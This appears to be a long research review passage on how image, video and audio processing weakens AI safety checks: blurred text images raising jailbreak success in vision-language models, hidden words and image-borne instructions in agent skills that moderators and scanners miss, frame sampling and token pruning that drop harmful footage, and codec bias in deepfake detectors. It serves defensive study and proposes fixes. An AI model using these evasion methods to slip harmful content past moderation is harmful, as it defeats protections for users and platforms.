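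The delay is consistent with this account, but it would also occur if blurred words simply took more layers to recognize, so it doesn't show that late recognition causes the model to comply. To test that, researchers would have to restore the missing early signal and see whether the refusals return.

Song and colleagues ruled out one simple alternative explanation, that small pictures produce too few tokens for the model to work with. They added blank space around the low-resolution pictures until they used as many tokens as the sharp ones. Attack success stayed high, at 69.4% for Qwen3-VL and 42.1% for Doubao. However, the extra tokens covered only blank space, so the number of tokens per letter did not increase.

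They also argue that the blurred pictures were familiar to the model, because a two-dimensional map of its activations showed them mixed in with sharp ones. This is weak evidence, because such maps can distort distances, and a picture can resemble familiar ones in general without resembling the examples used to train the model to refuse.

Another possibility is that models reason less about pictures, and so might skip a safety judgement. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on the same tasks as text and as images. With images, answers were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the step-by-step work. But reduced reasoning would affect sharp pictures too, and the tests cited in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* found longer reasoning with images. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which is built to reason before it answers, also had one of the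 largest increases in Song and colleagues' test.

Pictures can also weaken refusals even when image quality is not reduced. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), moving a whole harmful instruction from text into an image raised attack success by an average of 11.6 points across three models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching even an irrelevant image can change whether a model refuses. These effects may partly explain why results differ between typed text and pictures, but not why they differ between sharp and blurred pictures.

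A more promising explanation is that refusals depend on how clearly the model reads the words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a neutral question together with either a harmful photo or a picture of harmful text. All ten refused more often when shown the text (61.7% to 100% of the time) than when shown the photo (10.4% to 93.4%). In each model, the team also found a small group of neurons, 88 on average, that drove refusals of typed requests. Disabling these neurons was the only change that also consistently reduced refusals of requests with pictures.

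If refusals rely on this text pathway, a blurred request might produce a signal strong enough for the model to answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. That would produce the same inverted U without any shortage of capacity. It would also fit *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which found that models answered questions in clean, large print almost as well as typed ones, and did worse as legibility fell.

The effect of low resolution is much better established than its cause. Song and colleagues tested other kinds of damage, but the results do not settle whether effort alone explains the effect. Blur raised attack success to 46.9% for Doubao and 64.9% for Qwen3-VL, while noise, distortion, missing patches and similar damage raised it only to between 9.5% and 17.8%. If effort alone mattered, equally difficult pictures should have similar effects, but the team did not match the types of damage for difficulty.

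### Transcribe, assess, then answer

The proposed repair does not depend on which explanation is right. Song and colleagues gave the model a prompt with three steps: transcribe the text in the picture, assess whether the transcript is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. For a picture I, transcript T, safety judgement S and response R, they describe this as

P(T, S, R | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T).

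The transcript matters most because the judgement depends on it rather than on the blurred picture. Models have had far more safety training on text than on images.

With this prompt, attack success for Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to about 4%. Three models refused none of 300 harmless document questions, and their answers became more accurate. But outputs were 102% longer on average.

It is less clear which step produced the result. The prompt also tells the model to look for harmful content, and the team did not test that instruction without the transcription. The formula is also an idealization, because all three steps happen in one response and the picture is still part of the model's input when it judges the transcript. Ordinary documents are an easy test for false refusals. A news report about a bombing or a page from a toxicology textbook would be harder.

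GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL always followed the three steps, but weaker models may not. Sun and colleagues asked models to transcribe a picture and solve the task in it, either in one response or in two calls. The open model InternVL3-8B solved 42.5% of school mathematics problems from the picture alone, 0% when it had to transcribe and solve in one response, and 87.9% with two calls. An operator of a small open model should therefore use separate calls for transcribing and solving.

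If the second call receives only the transcript, a guard can also check exactly what the model uses, as with speech, but the model loses everything else in the picture. In Sun and colleagues' tests, several models failed every programming task with two calls, probably because the transcript lost the indentation that code depends on. A service that needs charts, layout or photos has to keep the picture, so a guard that reads only the transcript checks only part of what the model receives.

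### Words that people can read and models miss

Transcription cannot help if the model never detects the words. On a social network, the greater risk is a message that every user can read but the moderation model can't. The opposite problem, hidden text in a PDF that reaches the model but not the person, matters most for prompt injection.

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built more than 4,500 posts with words hidden in pictures. In some, the arrangement of people and objects in a scene formed the letters, while in others, objects such as seashells spelled out the word. The researchers compared people with 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

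*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Each of its 300 pictures contained two overlaid texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading.

| Text to read | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words formed by a scene | 95.8% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Words spelled with objects | 97.0% | 28.8% to 90.6% |
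| Soft shading, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Soft shading, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

The human scores for concealed words came from four people who knew there was something to find. In a larger group who did not know, between 64% and 71% judged the posts with words formed by the scene harmful. Those rates are still far higher than the rates at which the models recognized the words, though the group saw only two posts of each type.

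The last two rows suggest that models fail because they transcribe the sharp outlines in the full-size picture and ignore the broad pattern, even when the prompt explains that there are two texts. Shrinking the picture removes the outlines, and the same models then read the shading almost perfectly. Models also recognized Li, Zhou and colleagues' concealed words more often in smaller copies. Hidden instructions that appear only after shrinking depend on a similar difference between fine and coarse detail.

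Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*, found the same pattern in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. They tested eight models on offensive words drawn at ten sizes, with the letters filled in eight different ways. Across all sizes, the models detected 45.3% of words filled with solid blocks but only 6.2% of those filled with small, pleasant English words. In 37 of 62 combinations of model and filling, detection fell significantly as the picture got larger, and it rose significantly in none.

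These detection rates are rough. Hua and West used only 20 words in each of two languages. They asked the models whether a picture's mood was negative, not whether the picture was harmful, so a model that read a mild swear word and called the picture neutral would count as having missed the word. They also didn't measure how well people could read the pictures.

Hua and West recommend shrinking pictures before moderation. The service should check the small copy as well as the full-size picture, because neither people nor models could read any of İncidelen and colleagues' sharp outlines at 64 pixels. By Anthropic's formula, a copy of 64 × 64 pixels adds only 9 tokens. The service can use the small copy only for the check and give the main model the full-size picture, which avoids the weaker refusals at low resolution.

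Training can also narrow the gap. After Li, Zhou and colleagues trained the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 examples of each type, the model's recognition of scene-formed words rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. The test hid words in the same styles as the training examples, so the model might still miss words hidden in a new style. Giving models three worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

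### Scanners that skip images

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Screening* that scanners used to vet add-ons for AI agents often missed malicious instructions in images. These add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when it needs them for a task.

Jia and colleagues propose ExecScan, a scanner that examines a skill's text, code and images together. It first compares what the skill is supposed to do with the files it opens, the programs it runs and the data it sends. It then generates five situations in which an agent might use the skill, identifies the instructions the agent would find in each, including those in images, and predicts the resulting actions. The scanner gives each situation a risk score and flags the skill if any score reaches a threshold.

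ExecScan detected 82% of 400 malicious skills, compared with 9.8% to 65% for six existing scanners. Almost all of its advantage on skills with instructions in images came from reading the images. In a test on 100 of these skills, removing image analysis cut detection from 92% to 1%, while removing the simulated situations cut it only to 88%. Adding a warning about images to the existing scanners' prompts did not raise their detection rates to ExecScan's level.

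ExecScan's weak point is false positives. It flagged 27.4% of 200 harmless skills from official repositories and vetted websites, but only 2 of 100 that the team had chosen as especially clean. At the higher rate, a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would reject more than a quarter of its legitimate submissions. Jia and colleagues suggest using the scanner as a second stage or to select skills for human review.

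## Video frames and image tokens that are dropped before the model reads them

Most video models take in only a sample of a clip's frames, and many then discard part of each sampled frame to save computation. Either step can remove content that any viewer would notice, so a safety check that relies on the model can miss it. Some harm also does not appear in any single frame.

### Gaps between sampled frames

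A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that takes 16 of them at even intervals. If the sample includes the first and last frames, there are 15 gaps of 120/15 = 8 seconds each. For a video of T seconds and a sample of N frames, the gap is

g = T / (N − 1).

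If sampled frames are g seconds apart, a shorter event that lasts L seconds and starts at a random moment has about an L/g chance of appearing in one of them.

| Length of video | Frames sampled | Gap | Chance of sampling a 4-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 16 | 8 seconds | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 120 | about 1 second | 100% |
| 1 hour | 32 | 116 seconds | about 3% |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | about 1 second | 100% |

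Even if the 16-frame sample includes the harmful event, the other 15 look harmless. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) argues that detection depends on the share of harmful frames, not their number. Sampling more frames may therefore not help a model that judges the whole sample at once.

Google's video guide, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, says that video is sampled at one frame per second by default, though developers can choose another rate. It warns that fast action may lose detail. Each frame uses 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution, so at the default rate the frames of a one-hour video can use about 929,000 tokens (3,600 × 258).

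Some Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model decides which parts of the video to load. This uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. The parts it loads depend on the user's question, so a safety check that samples evenly may examine different frames from the ones the model uses. Google recommends sampling frames at a fixed rate for tasks that need precision across the entire clip, and moderation usually needs that precision.

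### Merging and pruning tokens

The model's image encoder turns each sampled frame into a grid of vision tokens, and many systems then reduce the number of tokens. Some merge neighbouring tokens, for example by averaging each 2 × 2 block in a 14 × 14 grid, which reduces 196 tokens to 49. A small object that filled one token then makes up only a quarter of the merged one. This loses detail much as shrinking a picture does, but it happens inside the model, after any check on the resized pixels.

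Pruning software gives each token an importance score, keeps the K tokens with the highest scores and deletes the rest. The scores usually come from attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token. Some methods also take the user's question into account.

Suppose the lowest-scoring token that is kept scores 0.0121 and the highest-scoring token that is dropped scores 0.0120. A tiny change in the picture can reverse their order, and the model then loses the first token completely and gains the second. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (2026) identifies such unstable rankings as the main reason compression makes models easier to mislead.

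A check and a model can therefore receive identical pixels but base their answers on different evidence. In the notation above, pruning is a late step in B that A may not include.

### Harmful footage that video models overlook

In August 2025, Cao, Song and colleagues tested five open video models: three from the LLaVA family, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. They added footage of violence, crime or pornography to ordinary videos in three ways, keeping it plainly visible to viewers, and asked each model whether the video contained such content. The table shows the average omission rate, the share of videos for which a model answered no.

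| Where the footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for a few seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small inset in every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Translucent layer over every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The researchers attribute these failures to three causes in the models' design. Sparse sampling skips short events, token merging blurs small details, and the language part of the model relies too much on text and too little on visual information. As evidence for the third cause, they found that the image encoder of one LLaVA model recognized harmful videos more often by itself than the full model did.

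Sampling alone cannot explain the first row. By the arithmetic above, many of the short segments should have appeared in at least one sampled frame, yet the models missed nearly all of them. The correct answers were also less reliable than they looked. When the researchers asked for details, one model placed an event 102 minutes into a video that was less than three minutes long.

Cao, Song and colleagues propose selecting frames by their relevance to the question, running an image model on randomly chosen frames, and giving visual information more weight. They did not test these remedies. ShareGPT4Video already selects key frames but still had omission rates of at least 90% in every condition.

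Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested a different remedy, cleaning the frames after sampling. They applied eleven defences, including the purifier DiffPure, to videos that had already fooled five models. The defences restored detection in only 4.9% of cases on average when the attack aimed to keep the footage out of the sample. A low rate is expected there because cleaning cannot bring back a frame the model never received, but the defences did no better when the footage was in every frame, restoring detection in 3.0% of cases.

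Zhu and colleagues also switched off token compression while using two of the defences on videos with harmful footage in every frame. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. For VideoLLaMA3, detection rose by 28 percentage points for pornography but fell by 4 for violence. Compression therefore causes part of the loss, but the models still missed 89% of these videos without it. All the test videos were harmful, so the experiment does not show whether false positives also increased.

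Sampling seems to matter less for videos in which nobody has hidden anything. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 300 TikTok videos. Gemini found 58% of the harmful ones when given the video file and 52% when given sampled frames. However, 68% of its warnings were correct with frames, compared with 59% with the file. Gemini also samples video files, by default at one frame per second, so both results probably come from samples rather than the full video.

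### Harm in the order of frames

Suppose three frames show a wallet in a stranger's bag, a person's hand holding the wallet beside the bag, and the wallet in that person's pocket. In this order, the frames show someone stealing the wallet, but in reverse they show someone giving it back. No single frame is enough to tell which happened.

Many video checks score each frame separately and block the video if the highest score exceeds a threshold, much as text guards do with the windows of a long prompt. Reordering the frames doesn't change the highest score. If a harmless video and a harmful one contain the same frames in different orders, a check that scores every frame and accepts the harmless video must also accept the harmful one. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* and show that it also applies to checks that average the features of all frames.

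Even a model built for video may not distinguish correctly ordered frames from shuffled ones. X-CLIP, which scores how well a video matches a text, gave 168 clips of real actions an average score of 0.2429 with their frames in the correct order and 0.2430 with the frames shuffled.

The researchers then measured how often such harm gets past a check on AI-generated videos. They gave LTX-Video, an open video generator, 52 descriptions of harmful actions from an existing benchmark. Each action breaks down into stages that look harmless. The generator made four clips per description, and the check scored 8 of the 97 frames in each clip. For 17 of the 52 descriptions (33%), at least one clip passed the check even though a vision-language model judged the clip harmful when shown the same eight frames in order. Rewording the descriptions made no statistically significant difference. The 33% rate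 is uncertain because the researchers set the check's threshold with only 30 harmless clips, and other plausible thresholds gave rates from 27% to 62%.

Across all the wordings and a second category of harm, 107 clips passed the check and were judged harmful. When the team scored all 97 frames of each clip, 35 of the clips had an unsafe frame that the check had not sampled. Checking more frames would catch these. The other 72 clips passed on every frame.

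Cao, Guo and colleagues tested whether people agreed by showing 61 of the harmful clips and 64 harmless controls to 110 participants. Each participant saw the clips in only one form and rated how strongly each clip showed the harmful content. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
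| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame, from clips that passed on all 97 frames | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Single frame, from sampling failures | 13.7% | 4.6% |

The difference between 5.4% and 4.6% could easily be due to chance, so people saw almost no harm in the individual frames either. The study included only clips that the vision-language model had already judged harmful, so the 70.6% is not an estimate of how often generated videos are harmful. The comparison between forms is more informative because it uses the same clips, and it suggests that a check can catch most of this harm without smooth motion. Eight frames may be enough if the check considers them together and in order.

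The team also tried the vision-language model as an order-aware detector. It scored 0.74 at telling the harmful clips from shuffled copies. People's ratings scored 0.84, and frame-by-frame checks scored 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The test was generous to the model because it had helped select the clips. The team did not measure the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary videos.

In an adaptive test, a search for clips that evade the detector reduced its score to 0.52. Adding the frame-by-frame check helped, because harm that remains after shuffling has to be visible in individual frames. The attacker still succeeded about 30% of the time against both checks together.

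### Right with every token, wrong after pruning

Two studies from September 2026 measured the effect of token pruning on still images. Both ran each picture through a model twice, once with all its tokens and once with fewer. They started with pictures that the model answered questions about correctly both times, then added an adversarial perturbation and counted how often the answer stayed correct with all the tokens but became wrong with fewer.

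Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, found such failures in 20.35% of cases on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which normally uses 576 tokens per picture. The rate was 12.04% when the model kept 192 tokens and 28.78% when it kept 32. When it kept all 576, the perturbations caused errors on only 6.92% of pictures, so a developer who tested only that setting would miss most of the problem.

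Li and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that the choice of tokens matters as well as their number. They swapped a small share of the kept tokens for deleted ones without changing the total. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the wrong answers, while swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42.0%. A deployed system could not use the second method as a defence because it does not know the right answer, but the result shows that useful evidence was present before pruning.

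Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, found higher rates in two newer models.

| Model | Accuracy retained under attack, all tokens | Wrong only after compression |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.3% | 46.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9% | 40.4% |

The researchers adapted the attack to each of the newer models, so these models are not necessarily more fragile. All three models kept similar shares of their tokens, mostly one in 9 or one in 18 depending on the task, but the newer ones lost more accuracy even on unaltered pictures. Qwen3.5's accuracy on those pictures fell from 89.55% to 65.10%, whereas the researchers had chosen LLaVA's settings to preserve at least 80% of its accuracy.

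Both attacks require access to the model's image encoder. The tests used ordinary questions about objects, scenes and printed text, so they do not measure how often a safety check would miss harmful content. But they show that results for a model that reads all its tokens cannot be assumed to hold for a compressed version, including one used as a guard.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that makes the ranking more stable. It scores the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the picture, averages each token's rank, and keeps the tokens with the best average. Important content should rank highly in every copy, whereas a ranking produced by a perturbation tends to change. With one pruning method, the defence reduced compression-only failures from 18.22% to 3.39%. Against an attacker who planned for it, the rate was 12.70%, compared with 17.04% without the defence. The encoder must also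 process four copies of each picture, which uses some of the computation that pruning saves.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors, each set to a false-positive rate of 5%. One compared answers before and after simple image transformations and caught 2.4% of the altered pictures, fewer than random flagging would. Another looked for unusual features and caught 13.4%. The best tracked activations through several parts of the model and caught 49.7%.

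### Pruning and refusals

Pruning can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request that it has understood. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on three benchmarks of harmful requests with pictures. Attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time with all tokens. Six pruning methods that each removed 75% of the tokens raised the rate to between 59.8% and 63.2%. Removing the same share at random gave a rate of 52.7%, so the increase came from which tokens the methods removed.

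Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods mostly delete background and so concentrate the model's attention on the harmful part of the picture. If S is the total attention weight of the harmful tokens and N that of the harmless ones, the harmful share is

ρ = S / (S + N).

With S = 3 and N = 7, the harmful tokens' share is 30%. If pruning reduces N to 2, their share rises to 60%, although the harmful tokens have not changed. In a separate test, making the model's attention more concentrated raised attack success from 58% to 65%, which supports this account. The proposed fix restores some background tokens and shifts attention toward them, which reduced attack success by up to 62%.

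Compression does not always weaken safety. Attacks succeeded less often, at rates of 46.8% and 32.0%, against two models that condense all tokens into a few learned summaries, but these models were trained separately, so compression may not be the reason. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) also argues that compression can make models more robust. Developers therefore have to test the specific method they use.

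### Finding where the evidence was lost

When a harmful video gets past a check, an operator can find the likely cause by rerunning the check and changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Change that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The check never sampled the content | Sample more frames | Use a higher frame rate and score frames individually |
| The model sampled the content, then merged or pruned it | Keep the same frames but use all tokens | Turn off compression for the check, or use a milder setting |
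| The harm is visible only across time | Show several frames together, in order and then shuffled | Add an order-aware check to the frame-by-frame one |

If none of these changes helps, the check may have received the evidence but failed to detect it, as often happened in Zhu and colleagues' tests without compression.

Some repairs need more computing resources than others. At 258 tokens per frame, sampling a two-minute video once per second instead of taking 16 frames in total increases the input from 4,128 to 30,960 tokens. A small image classifier can score the extra frames with fewer resources because it does not have to hold them all in memory at once. A service that must keep a low frame rate can at least start sampling at a random moment, so that nobody can predict which frames it will skip.

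## Detectors of synthetic and known illegal media after re-encoding

Some safety checks estimate whether AI generated a picture or recording, or whether it is a copy of known illegal material, such as an image of child sexual abuse. They work on files that phones, messaging apps and platforms have compressed and resized, often more than once. Many detectors of AI-generated media rely on faint traces that a codec can remove or imitate, so an ordinary upload can change their result even when nobody is trying to evade them.

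### The file format as a false clue

A generated picture can look just like a photo, so detectors search for low-level traces, such as regularities that a generator leaves in fine texture. JPEG compression discards much of this texture by rounding its coefficients, and leaves traces of its own. In GenImage, a large public collection, the real photos were JPEG files and the generated pictures were lossless PNG files. A detector trained on such a collection can get many answers right by treating compression as a sign of a real photo. It may then label an uncompressed photo as generated, or a generated picture as real after a messaging app has compressed it.

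In May 2026, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, produced this error on purpose. They trained three small detectors on the same photos and matching generated pictures, and varied only which of them had gone through JPEG. Each detector gives a picture x a score C(x) from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated". The effect of a transformation T, such as compression, is

shift = C(T(x)) − C(x).

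If compression only destroys evidence, the scores of real and generated pictures both move towards 0.5, so their average shifts have opposite signs and roughly cancel. If the detector uses compression as a clue, both groups' scores move in the same direction. Ricker and colleagues therefore measure bias by adding the two average shifts, taking the absolute value of the sum, and averaging the result over all quality settings, which gives a value from 0 to 2.

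| Pictures compressed for training | Average shift, real photos | Average shift, generated pictures | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random quality | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Real photos only | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Generated pictures only | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

A standard robustness test compresses all test pictures equally and measures accuracy. It would give similar results for the two biased detectors, although one mistakes compressed pictures for real photos and the other for generated ones.

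Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors. Five had a JPEG bias below 0.3, but the sixth, AIDE, scored 1.07. Compression lowered AIDE's scores towards "real" by an average of 0.55 for real photos and 0.53 for generated pictures, yet its accuracy improved. The real photos must have had an average score of at least 0.55 before compression, so AIDE was probably calling many of them generated, and compression corrected those errors. AIDE's verdicts depend mostly on how compressed a picture is, but a platform that looked only at accuracy could conclude that compression helps it.

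Three of the six detectors reacted more strongly to WebP, another lossy image format, than to JPEG, and two tended to give enlarged pictures higher scores and shrunken ones lower scores. The least biased detector for JPEG was B-Free, which was trained on fake pictures generated from the real ones so that both had similar content and processing. All six showed bias for at least one transformation. The laboratory tests applied one change at a time, whereas an upload to a social network may combine several.

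### When compression seems to help

Some detectors need no training on labelled examples, so they cannot learn the file format that way, but the test data can still mislead evaluators. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined a detector that condenses and rebuilds a picture using the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, then measures the change with a second network. Generated pictures usually change less than photos do.

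The June 2026 audit used 800 photos and 700 generated pictures from GenImage. It reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random photo. Guessing gives 0.5. With one measuring network, AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after JPEG compression at quality 50. Zhou and Wang attribute much of this increase to the file formats. The photos had already been compressed as JPEGs, so another round changed them less than it changed the generated pictures.

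They then saved every picture as a JPEG at quality 95 and repeated the test. Compression now raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.760, half the earlier increase from 0.740 to 0.762, and almost all of the remaining increase came from pictures made by one older generator, BigGAN. This correction equalizes only the last round of compression, because the photos had now been compressed twice and the generated pictures once. With a different measuring network, AUROC fell under compression both before and after the correction. The correction changed no detector's AUROC on otherwise unaltered pictures by more than about 0.01, so in this case the file formats mainly distorted the conclusion about robustness.

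A more extreme case appeared in September 2026 in *Fusion Under Component Failure*. Singh, Verma and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all saved as JPEG files. They examined the tables of rounding steps in the file headers only after a reviewer's question. In the 250 files they checked from each class, all the real photos had the same table and all the generated faces shared a different one. The steps added up to 1,483 for the photos and 375 for the generated faces, so a program could sort the files without decoding any pixels.

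The best detector, a version of AIDE, had an AUROC of 0.996 on these faces. On 80 screenshots, it scored 0.456 (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.59), which is consistent with guessing. The detector may have lost a compression clue it relied on, or it may work badly on pictures other than faces. Compressing both classes of faces identically and testing again could separate these explanations, but Singh and colleagues have not done this. The first explanation is plausible because the photos were more heavily compressed than the other class, and compression pushed the version of AIDE in Ricker and colleagues' test towards answering "real".

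Developers can reduce this problem by matching the format, size and compression histories of real and generated training pictures. Evaluators should also test mismatched cases, such as compressed photos with uncompressed generated pictures, because users will not upload both kinds at the same quality.

### Synthetic speech and neural codecs

Studies of synthetic speech detection usually report the equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each recording, and the operator sets a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but flags more real speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and a rate above that means the detector tends to give real speech higher scores than fake speech.

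Even a low EER can mean many false alarms. At an EER of 5%, if one recording in 1,000 is fake, the detector flags about 50 real recordings for every fake it catches. Deployed services may do worse than the published figures, because an EER is measured at the threshold that makes the false alarm and miss rates equal on each test, but a service must choose its threshold in advance.

Abdullah, Khan and Malik passed real and fake recordings through seven neural codecs, which use trained networks to compress and rebuild sound (*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, October 2026). The table shows seven detectors' equal error rates (EERs) on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech.

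| Detector | Trained on codec-made speech | Original recordings | MP3, AAC or Opus at 12 kbps | Average of seven neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | no | 0.83% | 13.13% | 7.54% |
| XLS-R-SLS | no | 0.24% | 7.33% | 6.21% |
| CLAD | no | 1.11% | 4.09% | 6.94% |
| RawNet2-RawBoost | no | 3.81% | 4.42% | 9.28% |
| W2W2-AASIST | yes | 3.81% | 14.87% | 17.59% |
| MMS-300M | yes | 0.69% | 18.34% | 29.47% |
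| XLS-R-2B | yes | 0.15% | 15.72% | 30.23% |

The detectors trained on codec-made speech were the most fragile because of how researchers create their training data. Many speech generators use the decoder of a neural codec as their last stage. Companies keep most of these generators private, so researchers imitate their output by running real speech through a codec and labelling the result fake. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat codec traces as evidence of fakery, and can then mislabel a real voice message that was compressed with a neural codec.

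On a second dataset, XLS-R-2B's EER rose from 1.01% to 51.2% after compression, which is no better than guessing. The detectors are harder to compare on this dataset because three of the other four had EERs of about 40% before any compression, so their accuracy could not fall much further. At 12 kbps, conventional codecs degraded AASIST and XLS-R-SLS more than neural codecs did on average, but at 96 kbps they had almost no effect on ASVspoof recordings.

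Compression can make a detector flag real speech as fake or miss fake speech, and the equal error rate (EER) does not show which has happened. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately by compressing only the real speech or only the fake speech. At low bitrates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made real speech look fake to the detector AASIST. X-Codec, which is designed to preserve meaning as well as sound, mainly hid the traces of fakes.

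Abdullah and colleagues propose training a detector on both the original and compressed versions of each recording, with the same label for both. Training also penalizes differences between the detector's internal representations of the two versions. This method reduced the average equal error rate (EER) after neural compression from 41.93% to 9.82% on one dataset and from 6.92% to 5.15% on another, compared with the same detector trained without compressed speech. On a third dataset, the EER after neural compression stayed at about 23%, and the EER for uncompressed recordings rose from 8.28% to 18.04%.

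The method did poorly on fakes from codec-based generators. On one benchmark of these, its equal error rate (EER) was 31.28%, compared with 3.67% for XLS-R-2B. Training a detector to ignore codec traces makes it less likely to flag compressed real speech as fake, but also removes some of the best evidence that speech from these generators is fake. A service that used both detectors would still have to decide which to trust when they disagreed.

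### Features that survive a telephone call

In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (November 2026), Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz tested 36 features, including pitch, loudness and the distribution of energy across frequencies, to find simple measurements that remain useful after a call. Only four differed strongly between real and fake speech in uncompressed training recordings, and all four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth. The synthetic voices had a lower, narrower and less variable first formant than the real ones. The telephone codec G.711 shifted these measurements by 13% to 51% of the gap between real and fake speech, while MP3 and AAC usually shifted them by 1% to 10%.

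A classifier using all 36 features had an equal error rate of 9.5% on uncompressed speech and 23.5% on the final test set. With only the four formant features, the rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. The final test set included uncompressed, internet and telephone audio, as well as synthesis methods absent from the training data.

| Final test condition | 36 features | Four features | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
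| Uncompressed | 18.0% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| G.722, wideband telephony | 18.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Opus | 20.8% | 21.8% | 36.8% |
| G.711 A-law, telephony | 25.0% | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| G.711 μ-law, telephony | 28.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GSM, mobile telephony | 24.1% | 22.3% | 35.8% |
| Public telephone network | 31.1% | 21.6% | 46.7% |

Unfamiliar synthesis methods caused more of the increase than compression did. The rate for the 36 features was already 18.0% on uncompressed recordings, so these methods account for 8.5 of the 14 percentage points. For the four features, they account for 4.6 of the 5.9 points.

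The four features give steadier results, but they still misjudge more than a fifth of recordings. Sukhdeve and colleagues recommend them as supporting evidence, for example to help an investigator explain what sounds wrong in a suspicious recording. With the larger feature set, training on compressed speech reduced the variation between conditions from 13.1 points to about 2, although three of the training codecs were also in the test.

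### A codec that preserves the evidence

All these repairs change the detector. Kim and colleagues instead changed the codec. They inserted small additional networks into DAC, making it 1.75% larger, and trained them with two goals. The decoded speech had to sound like the original, and the detector AASIST had to keep separating real speech from fake. If s is AASIST's score for a decoded recording, y is +1 for real speech and −1 for fake, and m is the required margin, the main penalty for losing evidence is

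max(0, m − y × s).

The penalty is zero once AASIST scores the recording far enough on the correct side, so the codec cannot reduce it further by exaggerating the difference.

At 0.5 kbps, the new codec reduced AASIST's equal error rate from 63.47% to 13.66%. It also reduced the error rates of two detectors that were not used in training, AASIST-L (from 45.93% to 14.78%) and RawNet2 (from 25.74% to 13.20%). Sound quality was close to that of a version trained only for quality.

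These are large gains, but 0.5 kbps is less than a tenth of the minimum bitrate for Opus. The remaining error is also many times the 0.83% that Abdullah and colleagues measured for AASIST on uncompressed ASVspoof recordings. The codec was trained on recordings labelled real or fake, so it may add clues for detectors as well as preserve the original ones. The RawNet2 results show that any such clues are not specific to AASIST, but all the training and tests used ASVspoof 2019. Messaging and telephone companies would also have to adopt the new codec, which helps only with recordings that have not already lost the evidence.

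### Recognizing copies of known images

Finding a known illegal image is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar one is synthetic, because the service has a reference to compare it with. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes, identifies exact copies but changes completely if a phone recompresses the picture. A perceptual hash describes the picture's visual content instead, so similar pictures get similar codes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are well-known examples.

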